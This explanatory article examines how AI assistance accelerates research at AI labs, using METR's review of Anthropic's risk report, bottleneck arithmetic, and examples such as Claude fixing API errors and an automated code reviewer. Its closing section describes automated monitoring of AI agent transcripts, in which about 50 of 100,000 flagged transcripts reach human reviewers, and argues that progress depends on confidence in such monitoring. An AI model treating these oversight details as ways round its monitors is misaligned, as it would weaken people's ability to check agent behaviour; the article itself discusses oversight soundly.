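METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. METR and Anthropic's disagreement is small compared with the uncertainty, since neither can reliably distinguish 1.8x from 2x. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

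METR's estimate doesn't show who produced the acceleration. A doubling could come from modest gains across the research staff or from large gains by a few people whose work everyone else depends on.

### When a few heavy users could be enough

A lab could speed up a great deal with little uptake if the right person used AI. Suppose ten people handle a steady flow of projects. Nine have half their time free, and the tenth, who reviews every project, is fully busy. If only the reviewer uses AI and doubles her speed, the team finishes twice as many projects with 10% uptake. If the other nine use it instead and double their speed, uptake is 90% but the team finishes no more projects than before.

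A heavy user can also build a tool that helps colleagues who never use an agent. In the original team of ten, a tool that made everyone 10% faster would raise the total from 1.9x to 2.09x with separate projects, from 1.54x to 1.69x in the shared project and from 1x to 1.1x in the steady flow. With separate projects, that gain is nearly twice what the team would get if the tool's builder went from 4x to 5x. If building it took her two weeks, the team would lose eight weeks of work at her pre-AI pace and recover it in just over four weeks.

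Anthropic describes several cases of this kind. In April 2026, one engineer oversaw Claude as it made more than 800 fixes, which cut a class of errors in the company's API (the interface other programs use to access its models) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, though probably nobody would have spent that long on these errors. Anthropic doesn't say whether the fixes sped up research or mainly helped customers.

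The engineer who used Claude to find out why training jobs were crashing is a clearer example for research. If 50 researchers could do nothing until those jobs ran again, fixing the problem in two hours instead of two and a half days would save them about 112 working days in total, compared with about two for the engineer. The real saving was probably smaller, because researchers can often switch to other experiments, as OpenAI's did in August.

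Anthropic has also built an automated Claude reviewer to ease the bottleneck in code review. It reads every proposed change before it can be merged, including code from engineers who write by hand. When Anthropic tested the tool on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic doesn't report how much time the tool saves human reviewers or how many false alarms it raises. If a person still has to read every change, the tool may improve quality without making review much faster.

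The company's monitoring of its own agents shows how much human work automation can replace at a bottleneck. Mint reports that one system flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and that people see only about 50 of them. At five minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take more than 200 full-time employees, while reading 50 takes one person about four hours.

This works only if the automated review sends people the cases that matter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", Kahn reports. If a lab stopped trusting its automated checks, it would have to slow its agents down or have people read far more of the transcripts, no matter how productive its heaviest users were.
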